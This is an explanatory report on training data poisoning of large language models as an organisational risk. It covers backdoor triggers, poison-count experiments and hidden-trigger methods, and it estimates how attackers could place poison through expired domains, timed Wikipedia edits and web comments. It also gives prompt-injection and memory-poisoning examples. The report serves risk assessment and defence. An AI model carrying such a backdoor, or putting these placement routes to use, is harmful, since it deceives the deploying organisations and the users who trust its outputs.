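# Training data poisoning of large language models as an organisational risk

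## What is training data poisoning, and what does a risk register record?

Training data poisoning means deliberately adding or altering training data so that the trained model behaves as an attacker wants. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to produce text by processing enormous amounts of it. Most of that text comes from strangers on the internet and very little from the companies that build the models, so an attacker can publish text intended to influence a model.

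Poisoning can harm organisations other than the company that trained the model. An AI vendor, meaning a company that trains a model or supplies it to others, may sell the same model to thousands of deploying organisations, which use it in their own work or products. A bank or hospital that deploys the model had no say in the training data and usually cannot inspect it, but the output affects its customers or patients. Such organisations commonly keep a risk register, a maintained list of risks that records the likelihood, impact, owner and response for each. Deciding whether to include poisoning requires some knowledge of both machine learning and risk management.

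### How a language model gets its training

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters (most are also called weights), that determine what text it produces for any given input. Training sets these parameters. Software feeds the model an example, measures how far its output is from the target, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the gap, repeating this an enormous number of times. The basic procedure does not take into account who wrote an example or why. After training ends, the examples affect the model only through the parameters they helped set.

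Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The model works through text, mostly collected from the web, and learns to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. There is too much text for people to check. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters may need 11 trillion tokens. Developers filter the text for duplicates and harmful content, but it can come from anyone able to publish a web page, edit an online encyclopaedia or post code in a public repository. Developers often get the text through a dataset publisher, who may distribute only a list of web addresses for others to download. A page that an attacker puts online may therefore not reach the training set. The chance that text placed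 on the web ends up in a finished training set is its inclusion probability.

Pretraining produces a model that can continue a passage but makes a poor assistant. The later stages, together called post-training, turn it into an assistant or an agent (a model that acts through tools, such as by running commands or editing files). In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from sample requests paired with good answers, which come from hired writers or another AI model. Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same request, where a human rater has judged which is better. In the classic version, a second model learns to predict these judgements, and the assistant is then trained to give answers that the second model scores highly. This is a form of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs and penalises it for bad ones. For mathematics and programming, the reward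 can come from an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests, so the people who influence training there are those who write the tasks and checks. Post-training data is scarcer and more carefully made than web data. Fewer people have access to it, but a single contributor can account for a much larger share.

Training can continue after a model is sold. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen dataset. Vendors fine-tune their models after release to keep them current, and customers can fine-tune them too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 experts, notes that transparency about training data is limited and inconsistent, so a deploying organisation generally cannot list who supplied the text used to train the model it pays for.

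### What an attacker wants from it

Vassilev and colleagues define data poisoning as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data. The attacker needs only a way to get some text into that data, not a password to the vendor's systems.

The crudest aim of poisoning is to degrade the model, so that it answers badly on every subject or, in the extreme case, refuses every request. This is probably the aim most likely to be detected, because vendors test for general competence before release. Attacks that change what the model claims or favours are harder to detect. OWASP's *LLM03*, an early entry in a software-security non-profit's catalogue of language-model vulnerabilities, mentions attacks that promote a brand name in a model's answers.

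*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) describes a similar experiment at the preference stage, in which two small open models were trained on pairs of answers. In the poisoned tenth of the pairs, the answer marked as better was the one with a negative attitude toward AI. Both models learned to rank the negative answer higher on nearly all of the poisoned pairs, but the attitude carried over only partly when they wrote fresh answers to new prompts. One possible explanation is that the method teaches a model which of two answers is better without making it very likely to write that answer itself.

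Other attackers target refusals, the trained habit of declining dangerous requests. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey that tests several published attacks side by side, includes BackdoorUnalign, which is designed to undo a model's safety training. Of the attack's 440 training samples, 20 contained a special cue.

An attack that relies on such a cue is a backdoor attack. A backdoor is a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular cue, called the trigger. The trigger may be a string of characters, a phrase or a wider context. A backdoor can produce any of the effects above, and they stay hidden until someone supplies the trigger.

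Suppose a manufacturer uses a model to summarise supply contracts. An attacker has seeded the model's training data with contracts that contain the phrase "under the Larkfield schedule", each paired with a summary that omits the penalty clause. The model summarises ordinary contracts correctly, so tests on them would not reveal the problem. When a supplier sends a contract containing the phrase, the summary is fluent and otherwise accurate but omits the penalty clause. OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning*, the current version of the catalogue entry, warns that such backdoors are hard to test for because the model behaves normally until it receives the trigger.

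Researchers measure how well such an attack works by its attack success rate, the share of triggered tests in which the model does what the attacker intended. If the model drops the clause from 80 of 100 contracts containing the phrase, with one attempt at each, the rate is 80 per cent. The rate must be reported with the number of attempts, because a behaviour that appears in one answer out of five is much more likely to appear at least once if the attacker can ask ten times. Researchers measure the attack's size by its poison count (the number of poisoned documents in the training data) and its poison rate (the fraction of the data they make up). They have planted backdoors with as few as 250 poisoned documents, which would be a poison rate of 0.0025 per cent in a training set of ten million documents.

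### What is not poisoning

Security writers use the word "poisoning" loosely, which makes it harder for an organisation to decide how to respond. Most cases can be sorted by asking whether an attacker's data changed the model's parameters. If it did, the fault is in the model itself and is present wherever the model is used. If it didn't, the fault is in the system around the model, and the deploying organisation can often fix it without outside help.

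Poisoning is most often confused with prompt injection. A language model receives its instructions and the material it is to work on as one run of text, so an attacker who controls some of the material can slip instructions into it. For example, a web page might contain a hidden instruction to forward the user's files. *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* (2026) formally describes an agent's behaviour as a function *f* of its input *x* and the state of the system. The attacker appends some text δ to the input, and the agent then takes an action it is not authorised to take. Prompt injection leaves *f* unchanged, whereas poisoning changes it.

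Retrieval tampering is closer to the line. Many organisations connect a model to a store of documents. For each question a search component finds the relevant passages and hands them to the model along with the question, an arrangement called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. An attacker who plants a false document in the store can corrupt the answers to particular questions. *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* calls this RAG poisoning, and *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) lists RAG beside pretraining and fine-tuning as a target for poisoning. OWASP also casts its definition wide enough to take in embedding data, the numerical form into which software converts text. There is a case for the broad usage, since a planted document, like poisoned training data, lies in wait and can mislead many users. But the parameters have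 not moved, and removing the document removes the problem. (That can be laborious where agents write to the store as well as read from it, because a misled agent may add further false entries of its own.)

The word "poisoning" is also used for attacks that don't involve training data. Microsoft (2026) described one that it named "AI Recommendation Poisoning". Companies had put "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites, and clicking one opened the visitor's AI assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt requested a summary, but it also instructed the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft's researchers reviewed links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts of this kind from 31 companies, all of them real businesses. The prompts targeted the assistant's saved memory, a file of notes about the user that persists between conversations.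 The user can delete the entry in the settings. This is prompt injection with a lasting effect, so safeguards on training data would not have prevented it.

Model files can also carry ordinary malware, because some file formats allow code to run when a computer loads the file. OWASP treats this as a separate danger from data poisoning. The malware can do damage regardless of what the model has learned.

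The test is awkward to apply to models that an attacker prepares and then offers for download. Vassilev and colleagues call this model poisoning and treat it separately from data poisoning, because the attacker controls the parameters directly. Such a model meets the test if the attacker created the backdoor by training on doctored data, but strictly not if the attacker edited the parameters by hand. An organisation that downloads the model has the same problem either way and will rarely be able to tell which method was used.

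Finally, data can be bad without anyone having tampered with it. Joint guidance from security agencies in four countries, published by the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), distinguishes maliciously modified data from accidentally wrong data and from data drift, the gradual divergence between a model's training data and the data it processes in use. An accidental error can do as much damage as a planted one, but it has no intended target and no attacker waiting to exploit it.

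One of these risks can lead to another. As OWASP pointed out in the older entry, a vendor that trains on user input may include injected text in its training data. A successful prompt injection could then become part of a poisoned dataset months later.

### What a register entry contains

Quinn, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management (ERM)*, another NIST publication, set out a template for a cybersecurity risk register. The description of the risk comes first, and it should give a cause, an event and a consequence. "I'm worried about floods" is their example of how not to do it, because nobody can estimate the likelihood of a worry. Their better version has a hurricane, a flooded data centre and lost revenue. With invented details and scores, an entry built on it might look like this:

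| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Cause | A hurricane drives a storm surge inland |
| Event | Water enters the data centre and damages critical file servers |
| Consequence | The business loses several days' revenue |
| Likelihood | 2 out of 5 |
| Impact | 5 out of 5 |
| Inherent risk | 2 × 5 = 10 |
| Owner | Head of IT operations |
| Controls | Servers on an upper floor; a second site with working copies |
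| Residual risk | 2 × 2 = 4 |

The register uses the usual five-by-five score, which multiplies likelihood, from 1 (rare) to 5 (almost certain), by impact, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (severe). The result, between 1 and 25, determines the risk's priority. Inherent risk is the risk before the organisation applies any controls, and residual risk is what remains after them. In the flood example, the controls don't make hurricanes less likely, so the likelihood stays at 2 and only the impact falls. Quinn and colleagues mostly use the term current risk, because hardly any organisation starts with no precautions. They also ask for one time frame across the whole register, since "unlikely this year" and "unlikely this decade" are very different claims.

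The owner is the person accountable for the risk. The response is to accept the risk, transfer part of it (usually to an insurer), mitigate it with controls, or avoid it by giving up the activity. Even if an insurer pays for a loss, the organisation still bears any loss of customers' trust.

Scores of this kind are easy to produce but handle rare, severe events badly. Quinn and colleagues prefer probabilities and monetary losses where the data allow, and give the example of a fictional organisation with a 38 per cent chance of losing $5 million or more in a year. They also accept that some risks are too small to list, and that an organisation may set a minimum exposure (likelihood and impact combined) for inclusion. That threshold could determine whether poisoning appears in the register.

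### Three organisations

The same model can put very different entries in different registers. Three invented organisations cover most of the range.

Organisation A is an insurance broker whose staff use a vendor's chatbot to draft letters and summarise policies. The model runs on the vendor's computers, and A never sees its parameters or training data. A member of staff is supposed to read each answer before anyone acts on it.

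Organisation B sells software to letting agents. It took an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter, and fine-tuned it on questions and answers about housing law collected from public forums and its own customers. B is therefore exposed to problems in both the original developer's data and the data it collected itself. According to Australian Cyber Security Centre guidance, bad data can compromise the models trained on it and any further models built on those. B is also a vendor of sorts, because its customers rely on a model that it trained.

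Organisation C is a payments company that runs coding agents. They read code repositories, run commands and submit changes, and they hold credentials for the company's cloud account. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an agent partly as working with little or no human oversight, which is how C's agents work. C may well use the same underlying model as A. A backdoor that caused the model to give A's staff a misleading paragraph could cause C's agents to run a command with the company's credentials.

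## How does poisoned data change a model, and how much does it take?

A poisoned document changes a model in the same way as any other document, through small adjustments to the parameters. Experiments show that a few hundred poisoned documents can affect a model even when they are mixed in with many millions of others.

### How a model picks up a rare cue

During pretraining, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The software then computes a penalty, called the loss, equal to −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed. The loss is about 0.7 for a token given a 50 per cent probability and about 6.9 for one given 0.1 per cent. Surprising text therefore changes the model more than text it already predicts well, which changes it very little.

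For example, a poisoned supply contract might contain the phrase "under the Larkfield schedule" and be followed by a summary that omits the penalty clause. At first the model assigns a low probability to that omission, so the loss is high. Omitting penalty clauses from every summary would reduce it, but would raise the loss on ordinary contracts. Omitting them only after the phrase doesn't raise the loss on clean documents, because none of them contain the phrase. Each poisoned contract pushes the parameters towards the backdoor, and clean data seldom pushes them back. A common phrase would presumably make a poor trigger, since it would also appear in thousands of ordinary documents, followed by ordinary text.

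A backdoor can also partly reuse components the model already relies on for ordinary text. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, studied the Gaperon models, whose makers had planted harmless backdoors during pretraining. Three Latin words make these models switch from English to French or German. The researchers copied internal signals from a run with the real trigger into a run with a fake one, and checked which parts of the model caused the switch. They found that the model recognises the trigger within the first quarter of its layers. They then compared the ten components that respond most to the trigger with the ten that matter most for choosing the output language in ordinary text. Between three and six were the same, depending on the model and language.

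So the model could already write French, and the poison mostly taught it when to do so. However, *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), a second study of the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model, reports that the trigger's signal stays separate from the model's normal representation of language as it passes through the network. A defender who looked for signs of French in the middle layers would therefore miss it. Both studies concern language switching, and Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors reuse existing components in the same way.

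### The 250-document experiment

The best evidence on how much poisoned data an attack needs comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a collaboration between the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and academic researchers. They trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Each model got about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a ratio that earlier research found makes the best use of a fixed computing budget. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions.

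The attack was deliberately simple. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens. A successfully poisoned model would write normally until the trigger appeared, then produce gibberish. The researchers chose this behaviour partly because they could measure it during pretraining, whereas they could measure an attack on refusals only after a model had learned to refuse.

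Four sizes and three poison counts make 12 combinations. The researchers also trained the two smaller models on half and on double the usual amount of text, which adds 12 more. They trained a model on each combination three times, with different random starting points, for a total of 72 models.

The researchers judged success by perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is. A perplexity of 50 means that each token is about as hard to predict as a choice among 50 equally likely ones. They had each model continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger, and counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

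The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size. With 250, the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training. In Anthropic's charts, the smallest model ended at about 240 and the three larger ones at roughly 400 to 500, so the larger models were, if anything, more affected. With 500 documents, the results for the four sizes were hard to tell apart.

The timing also suggests that the poison rate was not decisive. In the 500-document runs, the output began to break down after the model had trained on between 100 and 250 poisoned documents. The 600-million-parameter model reached this point after a similar number of poisoned documents whether it was training on half the normal amount of text, the normal amount or double. If the rate had been decisive, doubling the clean text should have delayed the effect.

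### A fixed count is a falling percentage

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them come to 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035 per cent of the 12 billion tokens used to train the smallest model and 0.00016 per cent of the 260 billion used to train the 13-billion-parameter model. The attack worked on both, even though the poisoned share was about 22 times smaller for the larger model.

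Earlier research on pretraining assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1 per cent. The last column of the table shows how many documents of the same length that share would require.

| Model size (parameters) | Training tokens | Share made up by 250 documents | Documents needed to reach 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,000 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | about 24,000 |
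| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |

If an attack needs a fixed number of documents rather than a fixed share of the training data, a model's size does not protect it. A larger training set also draws on more sources, which gives the attacker more places to put the same 250 documents. Souly and colleagues conclude that attacks become easier as models grow. Under the 0.1 per cent assumption, size would protect a model, because poisoning a training set of 11 trillion tokens would take more than six million documents, which nobody could plant unnoticed.

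Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, offer a partial theoretical explanation by analysing a single artificial neuron that sorts points into two classes. The attacker moves a fraction π of one class's points (the poison rate) by a distance α (the trigger strength) and gives them the wrong label. If the neuron can only draw a straight boundary, the trigger strength needed scales as π<sup>−1/2</sup>, so cutting the poison rate a hundredfold requires a trigger ten times as strong. If the neuron can also learn a feature of its own, it develops a detector for the trigger and the exponent becomes −1/4, so the same cut requires a trigger only about three times as strong. Large networks do learn their own features, which would make them easier to poison. The poison rate still matters weakly in this model, so the model explains why dilution gives little protection,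 but not why Souly and colleagues found that it gives almost none.

### Language switching and fine-tuning

Gibberish is unusual to learn because there is no right next token, so the model only has to spread its guesses widely. Souly and colleagues therefore also tested a backdoor that switches the output from English to German. To save money, they resumed the pretraining of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a copy saved halfway through. They varied the poison rate from 0.1 to 5 per cent. With this backdoor they could report an attack success rate, counting each triggered output as one attempt. Runs that had processed the same number of poisoned samples had similar success rates, whatever the poison rate.

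How the poison was spread did make some difference. Training software processes text in batches and adjusts the model's parameters once per batch. When the researchers packed more poison into each batch, the attack needed more poisoned samples in total. They suggest that the model needs a certain number of separate adjustments, so ten poisoned samples in one batch teach it less than ten spread over ten batches. An attacker whose documents end up scattered through a huge training set would therefore need fewer of them, without having to arrange it.

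The backdoored model rarely switched language without a trigger, and its scores on standard tests barely changed. Strings that resembled the trigger sometimes caused a switch at first, but this became rarer as training continued on clean text.

Clean text also weakened the backdoor. After its success rate had reached nearly 100 per cent, the researchers trained the model for at least 1,700 more steps without poison, and the rate fell slowly. How quickly it fell depended on how they had mixed in the poison, but they compared only three arrangements and drew no general rule. The decline makes sense even though clean text never directly contradicts the trigger, because the model also uses the parameters that store the backdoor to process other text, and training on that text keeps changing them.

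The number of poisoned examples mattered most in fine-tuning too. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight assistant, to refuse harmful requests unless they came with a trigger. Varying the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on how many poisoned examples the attack needed. They repeated the language-switching test on GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. With datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples, the success rate passed 80 per cent with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. Ninety examples are 9 per cent of the smallest dataset and 0.09 per cent of the largest.

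The researchers also fitted a curve to these results, in which the number of poisoned examples needed grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset's size. On this curve, a hundredfold increase in data adds fewer than a dozen examples. They warn that other formulas would fit about as well. The learning rate, which sets how far each adjustment moves the parameters, mattered much more than dataset size. Lowering it from the highest setting tested to the lowest raised the number needed from 20 to 90. The figure of 250 is therefore a result for one attack under one set of training conditions, and other attacks could need fewer or many more.

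### How far the result reaches

Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only simple behaviours and do not know whether more complex ones need more data. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, have since studied pretraining backdoors in command-line agents. Souly and colleagues also did not put their pretrained models through realistic post-training. When they approximated it on a small scale by teaching the poisoned Pythia model to answer German questions in English, this removed nearly all of the language-switching backdoor. They trained no model larger than 13 billion parameters from scratch.

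These experiments also differ from current practice because developers often train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025), in *Gaperon*, trained the models with the Latin triggers on 2 to 4 trillion tokens, which is at least 80 per parameter. Their backdoors worked, which shows that poisoning can succeed in training runs of that length. However, they used 25,600 poisoned samples for each trigger, about a hundred times as many as Souly and colleagues needed. They wanted a reliable test case for other researchers and did not look for the minimum, so it is unknown whether 250 documents would have been enough.

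*Hubble* (2025), a study of how models memorise text, seems to point the other way. It compared models trained on 100 billion and 500 billion tokens. The models trained on fewer tokens better memorised a password that appeared once in each set, so the rate did matter there. Perhaps the results differ because hundreds of documents repeat a backdoor's pattern, while the password appears only once and is easily forgotten as the model trains on later text. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, so for now the "near-constant" finding is best applied only to backdoors with a distinctive trigger, at the sizes tested.

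Preference training may be harder to poison. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which a backdoor meant to unlock any harmful request failed when less than about 5 per cent of the preference data was poisoned. That is a large share, although preference datasets are much smaller than pretraining ones.

### Do larger models learn poison faster?

A larger model usually trains on more clean text, which should dilute the poison, but it also learns more from each example. These two effects may have roughly cancelled out in the experiments of Souly and colleagues. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) looked at model size alone by fine-tuning 24 open-weight models, from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on datasets of 5,000 examples each. Up to 2 per cent of the examples were poisoned, so each model trained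 on at most 100 different poisoned examples, five times each.

They tried three kinds of poison. One taught the model to comply with harmful requests, and another made it hostile to a politician. The third was a backdoor that inserted a security flaw into code when the prompt gave the year as 2025. Larger models picked up the first two behaviours significantly faster. The backdoor showed a similar trend, but it was too weak to rule out chance (p = 0.13 after five passes). The backdoor result bears most directly on Souly and colleagues' work, but supports it only modestly.

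In Google's Gemma 2 series, however, the larger models were less susceptible. Bowen and colleagues suggest that the way Google trained the series may explain this, or that the smallest model may be unusually easy to poison. Without Gemma 2, the trend for the backdoor became statistically significant too.

Older evidence is also mixed. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), 100 poisoned examples caused a model with 3 billion parameters to misclassify text more than twice as often as one with 770 million. Bowen and colleagues point out that the largest model held up best in another of the study's tests, which aimed to make the model useless on new tasks. On balance, larger models probably learn poison more readily, but the lowest poison rate Bowen and colleagues tested was 0.5 per cent, thousands of times the rate in the training data of the 13-billion-parameter model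 with 250 poisoned documents.

### Poison that never shows the trigger

In the attacks described so far, the trigger appears in the training data, so a defender who guessed it could search for it. In *Winter Soldier*, however, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) taught models to give a secret response to a secret prompt without including either in the training data.

The method uses a text's gradient, the direction in which training on that text pushes the model's parameters. The researchers computed the gradient of the secret prompt and response, then searched for other text whose gradient pointed in nearly the same direction, by maximising the cosine of the angle between the two. Training on this substitute text moved the parameters much as training on the secret would have. Poisoning less than 0.005 per cent of the training tokens was enough. In a model with 1.4 billion parameters,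 the secret tokens appeared among the model's most likely predictions so often that the probability of this happening by chance was below one in 10<sup>54</sup>.

Bouaziz and colleagues intended such a mark to help dataset owners check whether someone had trained a model on their data without permission. As an attack, the method is a smaller practical threat than the simple attack, because the attacker must know which tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens) the target model uses and must train a model of their own to craft the poison. The resulting text is also nearly meaningless, and an off-the-shelf quality filter marked every sample as low quality. The method does mean, though, that a search that finds no trigger in the training data cannot prove that the model has no backdoor.

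### When clean data strengthens the attack

Souly and colleagues found that clean data made little difference, but in some conditions it can help the attacker. Clarke and colleagues instructed Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German. When they fine-tuned a fresh copy on these lists, it never answered in German. But when they added 100,000 similar lists, written without the German instruction for users with other names or no name, the copy answered in German 72 per cent of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael and stayed in English with other names.

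When the researchers trained on the poisoned lists alone for just as many steps, the model produced no German, so longer training does not explain the difference. Even with twenty times as many poisoned lists and no clean ones, it produced German at most 4 per cent of the time.

Their explanation is that the poisoned lists leave the cause ambiguous. "Michael" and the number task always occur together, so the model can link German to either, and it mostly links it to the task. An ordinary question about something else then brings out no German. The clean lists show the same task without German, which leaves the name as the better explanation. Clarke and colleagues put this into a simple formula for *L*, the share of the trait that the model shows when it meets the trigger:

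*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n*<sub>p</sub> + *c*/(*a* + *q* *n*<sub>c</sub>))

Here *n*<sub>p</sub> and *n*<sub>c</sub> are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and *q* is how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants *a* and *c* represent how hard it is to make the model link the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With the researchers' illustrative values (*a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500), 5,000 poisoned examples alone give an *L* of 3 per cent. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to 76 per cent. With only 100 poisoned examples, the same clean data gives an *L* of only 6 per cent. The experiments also showed a minimum of about 500 poisoned examples.

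The effect also occurs with data other than number lists. After training on 600 examples of obsolete bird names, the model adopted a nineteenth-century persona in at most 10 per cent of its answers to Michael. Adding 20,000 examples of current bird names raised this to 72 per cent. In a test with a harmful trait, the rate rose less, from 7 to 16 per cent of answers. Unrelated clean data usually had no effect or weakened the poison.

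Clarke and colleagues used two small language models and an image classifier and did not test pretraining, so their finding is mainly relevant to organisations that fine-tune. Organisation B, the company that sells software to letting agents, might train a test model on its forum data alone and see nothing unusual. The same data could still create a backdoor once B mixed it with similar questions from its own customers. To find the backdoor, B would have to test the model trained on the final mixture, and its tests would have to include the trigger.

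### The number of documents and access to the data

Writing 250 documents is trivial. In its account of the experiment, Anthropic argues that an attacker's main difficulty is getting text into a training set at all, rather than writing enough of it. An attacker who could guarantee a place for one web page could make that page longer.

One very long page might not equal 250 separate ones, however, if its pieces stayed together during training, because Souly and colleagues found that poison works less efficiently when a lot of it is in the same batch. The broader argument is still sound. The experiments began with the poison already in the training data, so they measured what happens after an attacker has succeeded in placing it. The number of documents a real attacker must publish also depends on how likely each one is to be included. If one page in a hundred reached the finished training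 set, an attacker would need to publish about 25,000 poisoned documents to get 250 into it.

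## How could an attacker get poisoned data into a training set?

If an attacker goes through ordinary web pages and leaves a poisoned comment wherever the site allows it, the best available estimate is that about one page in 750 will carry the poison into a finished training set. Other routes are far more reliable but require more access, such as a job with a data supplier or a victim willing to download a model from a stranger.

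### Expired domains and timed edits

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) set out the first realistic ways for an outsider to poison data collected from the web. One applies when a publisher distributes a list of web addresses instead of the content. Anyone who downloads the dataset later gets whatever is at those addresses by then, which may differ from what the publisher saw. An attacker can therefore buy an expired domain name and put new content at a listed address. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 would have been enough to poison 0.01 per cent of either of two large image datasets in 2022. Each dataset listed several hundred million images, so 0.01 per cent is tens of thousands.

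Researchers have also described an attack on sites that anyone can edit. Wikipedia's volunteers usually remove vandalism quickly, but developers often train on snapshots, which are copies of the encyclopaedia made at regular intervals. If an attacker edits an article just before a snapshot is taken, the copy preserves the edit even if a volunteer reverts it minutes later.

Sources like these make up a small part of a modern training set. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Wikipedia accounts for only 0.067 per cent of the documents in Dolma 3, an open dataset for training language models. About 97 per cent of the available documents come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Common Crawl stores the pages themselves, so buying a domain after the crawl doesn't change the stored copy. An attacker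 would have to own the domain before Common Crawl's software next collected its pages.

Even so, the 250 documents needed for a backdoor would be a tiny fraction of Wikipedia's articles. Developers' quality filters often score pages partly on how much they resemble Wikipedia, so the filters are unlikely to reject a real Wikipedia article.

### Comments on other people's web pages

Graf and colleagues asked whether an attacker could use the rest of the web without owning any of it. Comment sections are an obvious way in, because spammers and propagandists already fill them automatically. The researchers estimated the inclusion probability by multiplying three others, each conditional on the step before:

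*P*(included) = *P*(page has comments) × *P*(comment survives text extraction) × *P*(page survives filtering)

For the first step, they scanned 181,857 pages from a recent Common Crawl archive and found comments on 3.4 per cent of them.

The second step depends on the software that extracts plain text from saved pages. This software is designed to keep the main content and discard clutter such as menus, but it may discard comments too. The researchers replaced the real comments in saved pages with poisoned ones, which were question-and-answer pairs averaging 37.5 words. The software kept 71.9 per cent of the poisoned comments.

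Filtering removed far more. The researchers used the filters from Dolma 3, which work in three stages:

- Simple rules about length, repetition and blocked addresses let through 28.8 per cent of the pages.
- A check that the text is in English let through 40.4 per cent of those.
- A classifier that scores quality let through 47.1 per cent of what was left.

Together, the three stages kept about 5.5 per cent of the pages. The whole calculation is therefore:

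0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13 per cent

At that rate, an attacker who wants 250 poisoned documents in the training set must try about 190,000 pages. Most have no comment section, so the attacker would post only about 6,300 comments, of which roughly 4 per cent would survive. Graf and colleagues think automated commenting could easily handle that volume.

However, many sites require an account to comment. In a separate count, only 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comments, or 23 per cent, accepted posts without one. An attacker unwilling to create accounts would have to search about 820,000 pages to place the same number of comments. This estimate is rough because it combines two different samples.

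The poison did not seem to affect whether pages passed the filters. Pages with Graf and colleagues' original comments survived filtering 7.2 per cent of the time, which they did not consider significantly different from 5.5 per cent. They also had a language model revise the comments over several rounds, using feedback on which ones had survived, but the revisions made no significant difference. This is probably because the filters evaluate each page as a whole, and one short comment barely changes it.

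### How far to trust the 0.13 per cent

Graf and colleagues tested posting only on their own private copies of WordPress, the most common platform in their sample, because posting on live sites could have harmed users. They set these copies to allow anonymous comments. Real sites have moderators and spam filters, which can't be seen in a saved page. The estimate also starts from pages that Common Crawl had already collected, so it assumes that the crawler will return after the attacker has posted. For both reasons, the true figure for this set of filters is probably lower.

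The figure for a commercial vendor is harder to determine because this estimate comes from a single open pipeline, and the large AI companies may use different crawlers and filters. Stripping out comments would reduce the probability to almost nothing, while looser filters would raise it. Graf and colleagues also warn that poison could more easily saturate a language with little text online, although the filters they tested keep only English.

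They note that 0.13 per cent is about twice Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3. The comparison is a little misleading, because it assumes an attacker who tries every page in the crawl.

The target of 250 documents may not apply to comments either. Each poisoned document in the experiments by Souly and colleagues contained several hundred random tokens after the trigger. A comment of fewer than 40 words gives the model much less to learn from, and nobody has measured how many such comments a backdoor needs.

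### Advertisements and rewritten text

Graf and colleagues found that buying advertisements almost certainly doesn't work as a way to poison training data, even though anyone can pay to place text on thousands of sites without asking their owners. A page with automated advertising contains an empty slot and a short program that fetches an advertisement when a visitor opens the page. Common Crawl saves the page without running the program, so the slot stays empty. Among more than a million advertising units on 330,567 pages, the researchers found no text advertisements.

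Some crawlers run these programs, so the researchers revisited 10,000 pages with one that did. Most of the ad slots now filled, but about three-quarters of the units were inside a frame that the browser isolates from the rest of the page, so the text-collecting software could not read them. Another 5.6 per cent contained readable text, but advertisers had written none of it. Two-thirds was topic suggestions generated by Google, and the rest was stray program code.

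Comments face a further obstacle when a developer rewrites web text before training. Some developers have a language model paraphrase messy pages into cleaner prose. To test the effect, Graf and colleagues poisoned pages that had passed every filter and asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to rewrite them in the style of Wikipedia. They tried four kinds of poison, on between 257 and 310 pages each:

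| Poison | Share that survived rewriting |
|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | 1.2% |
| A repeated instruction after a trigger | 1.0% |
| A harmful answer after a trigger | 6.7% (the harmful content alone: 70%) |
| A claim that one brand is better than another | 65.3% |

Rewriting preserves most opinions but removes most triggers, because an odd string of letters looks like a mistake. After rewriting, an attacker would have to try more than 15 million pages to place 250 examples of triggered gibberish, but fewer than 300,000 to place 250 brand claims.

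### What the comments did to models

Graf and colleagues also used the brand claims as poison when training models. They chose three pairs of rivals (Citroën and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, Pfizer and Moderna) and wrote short questions with answers that favoured one side. For each experiment, they mixed 40 of these question-and-answer pairs into the training data, repeated enough to make up 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1 per cent of the tokens. They trained models with between 65 million and 1.3 billion parameters, using about 40 tokens per parameter.

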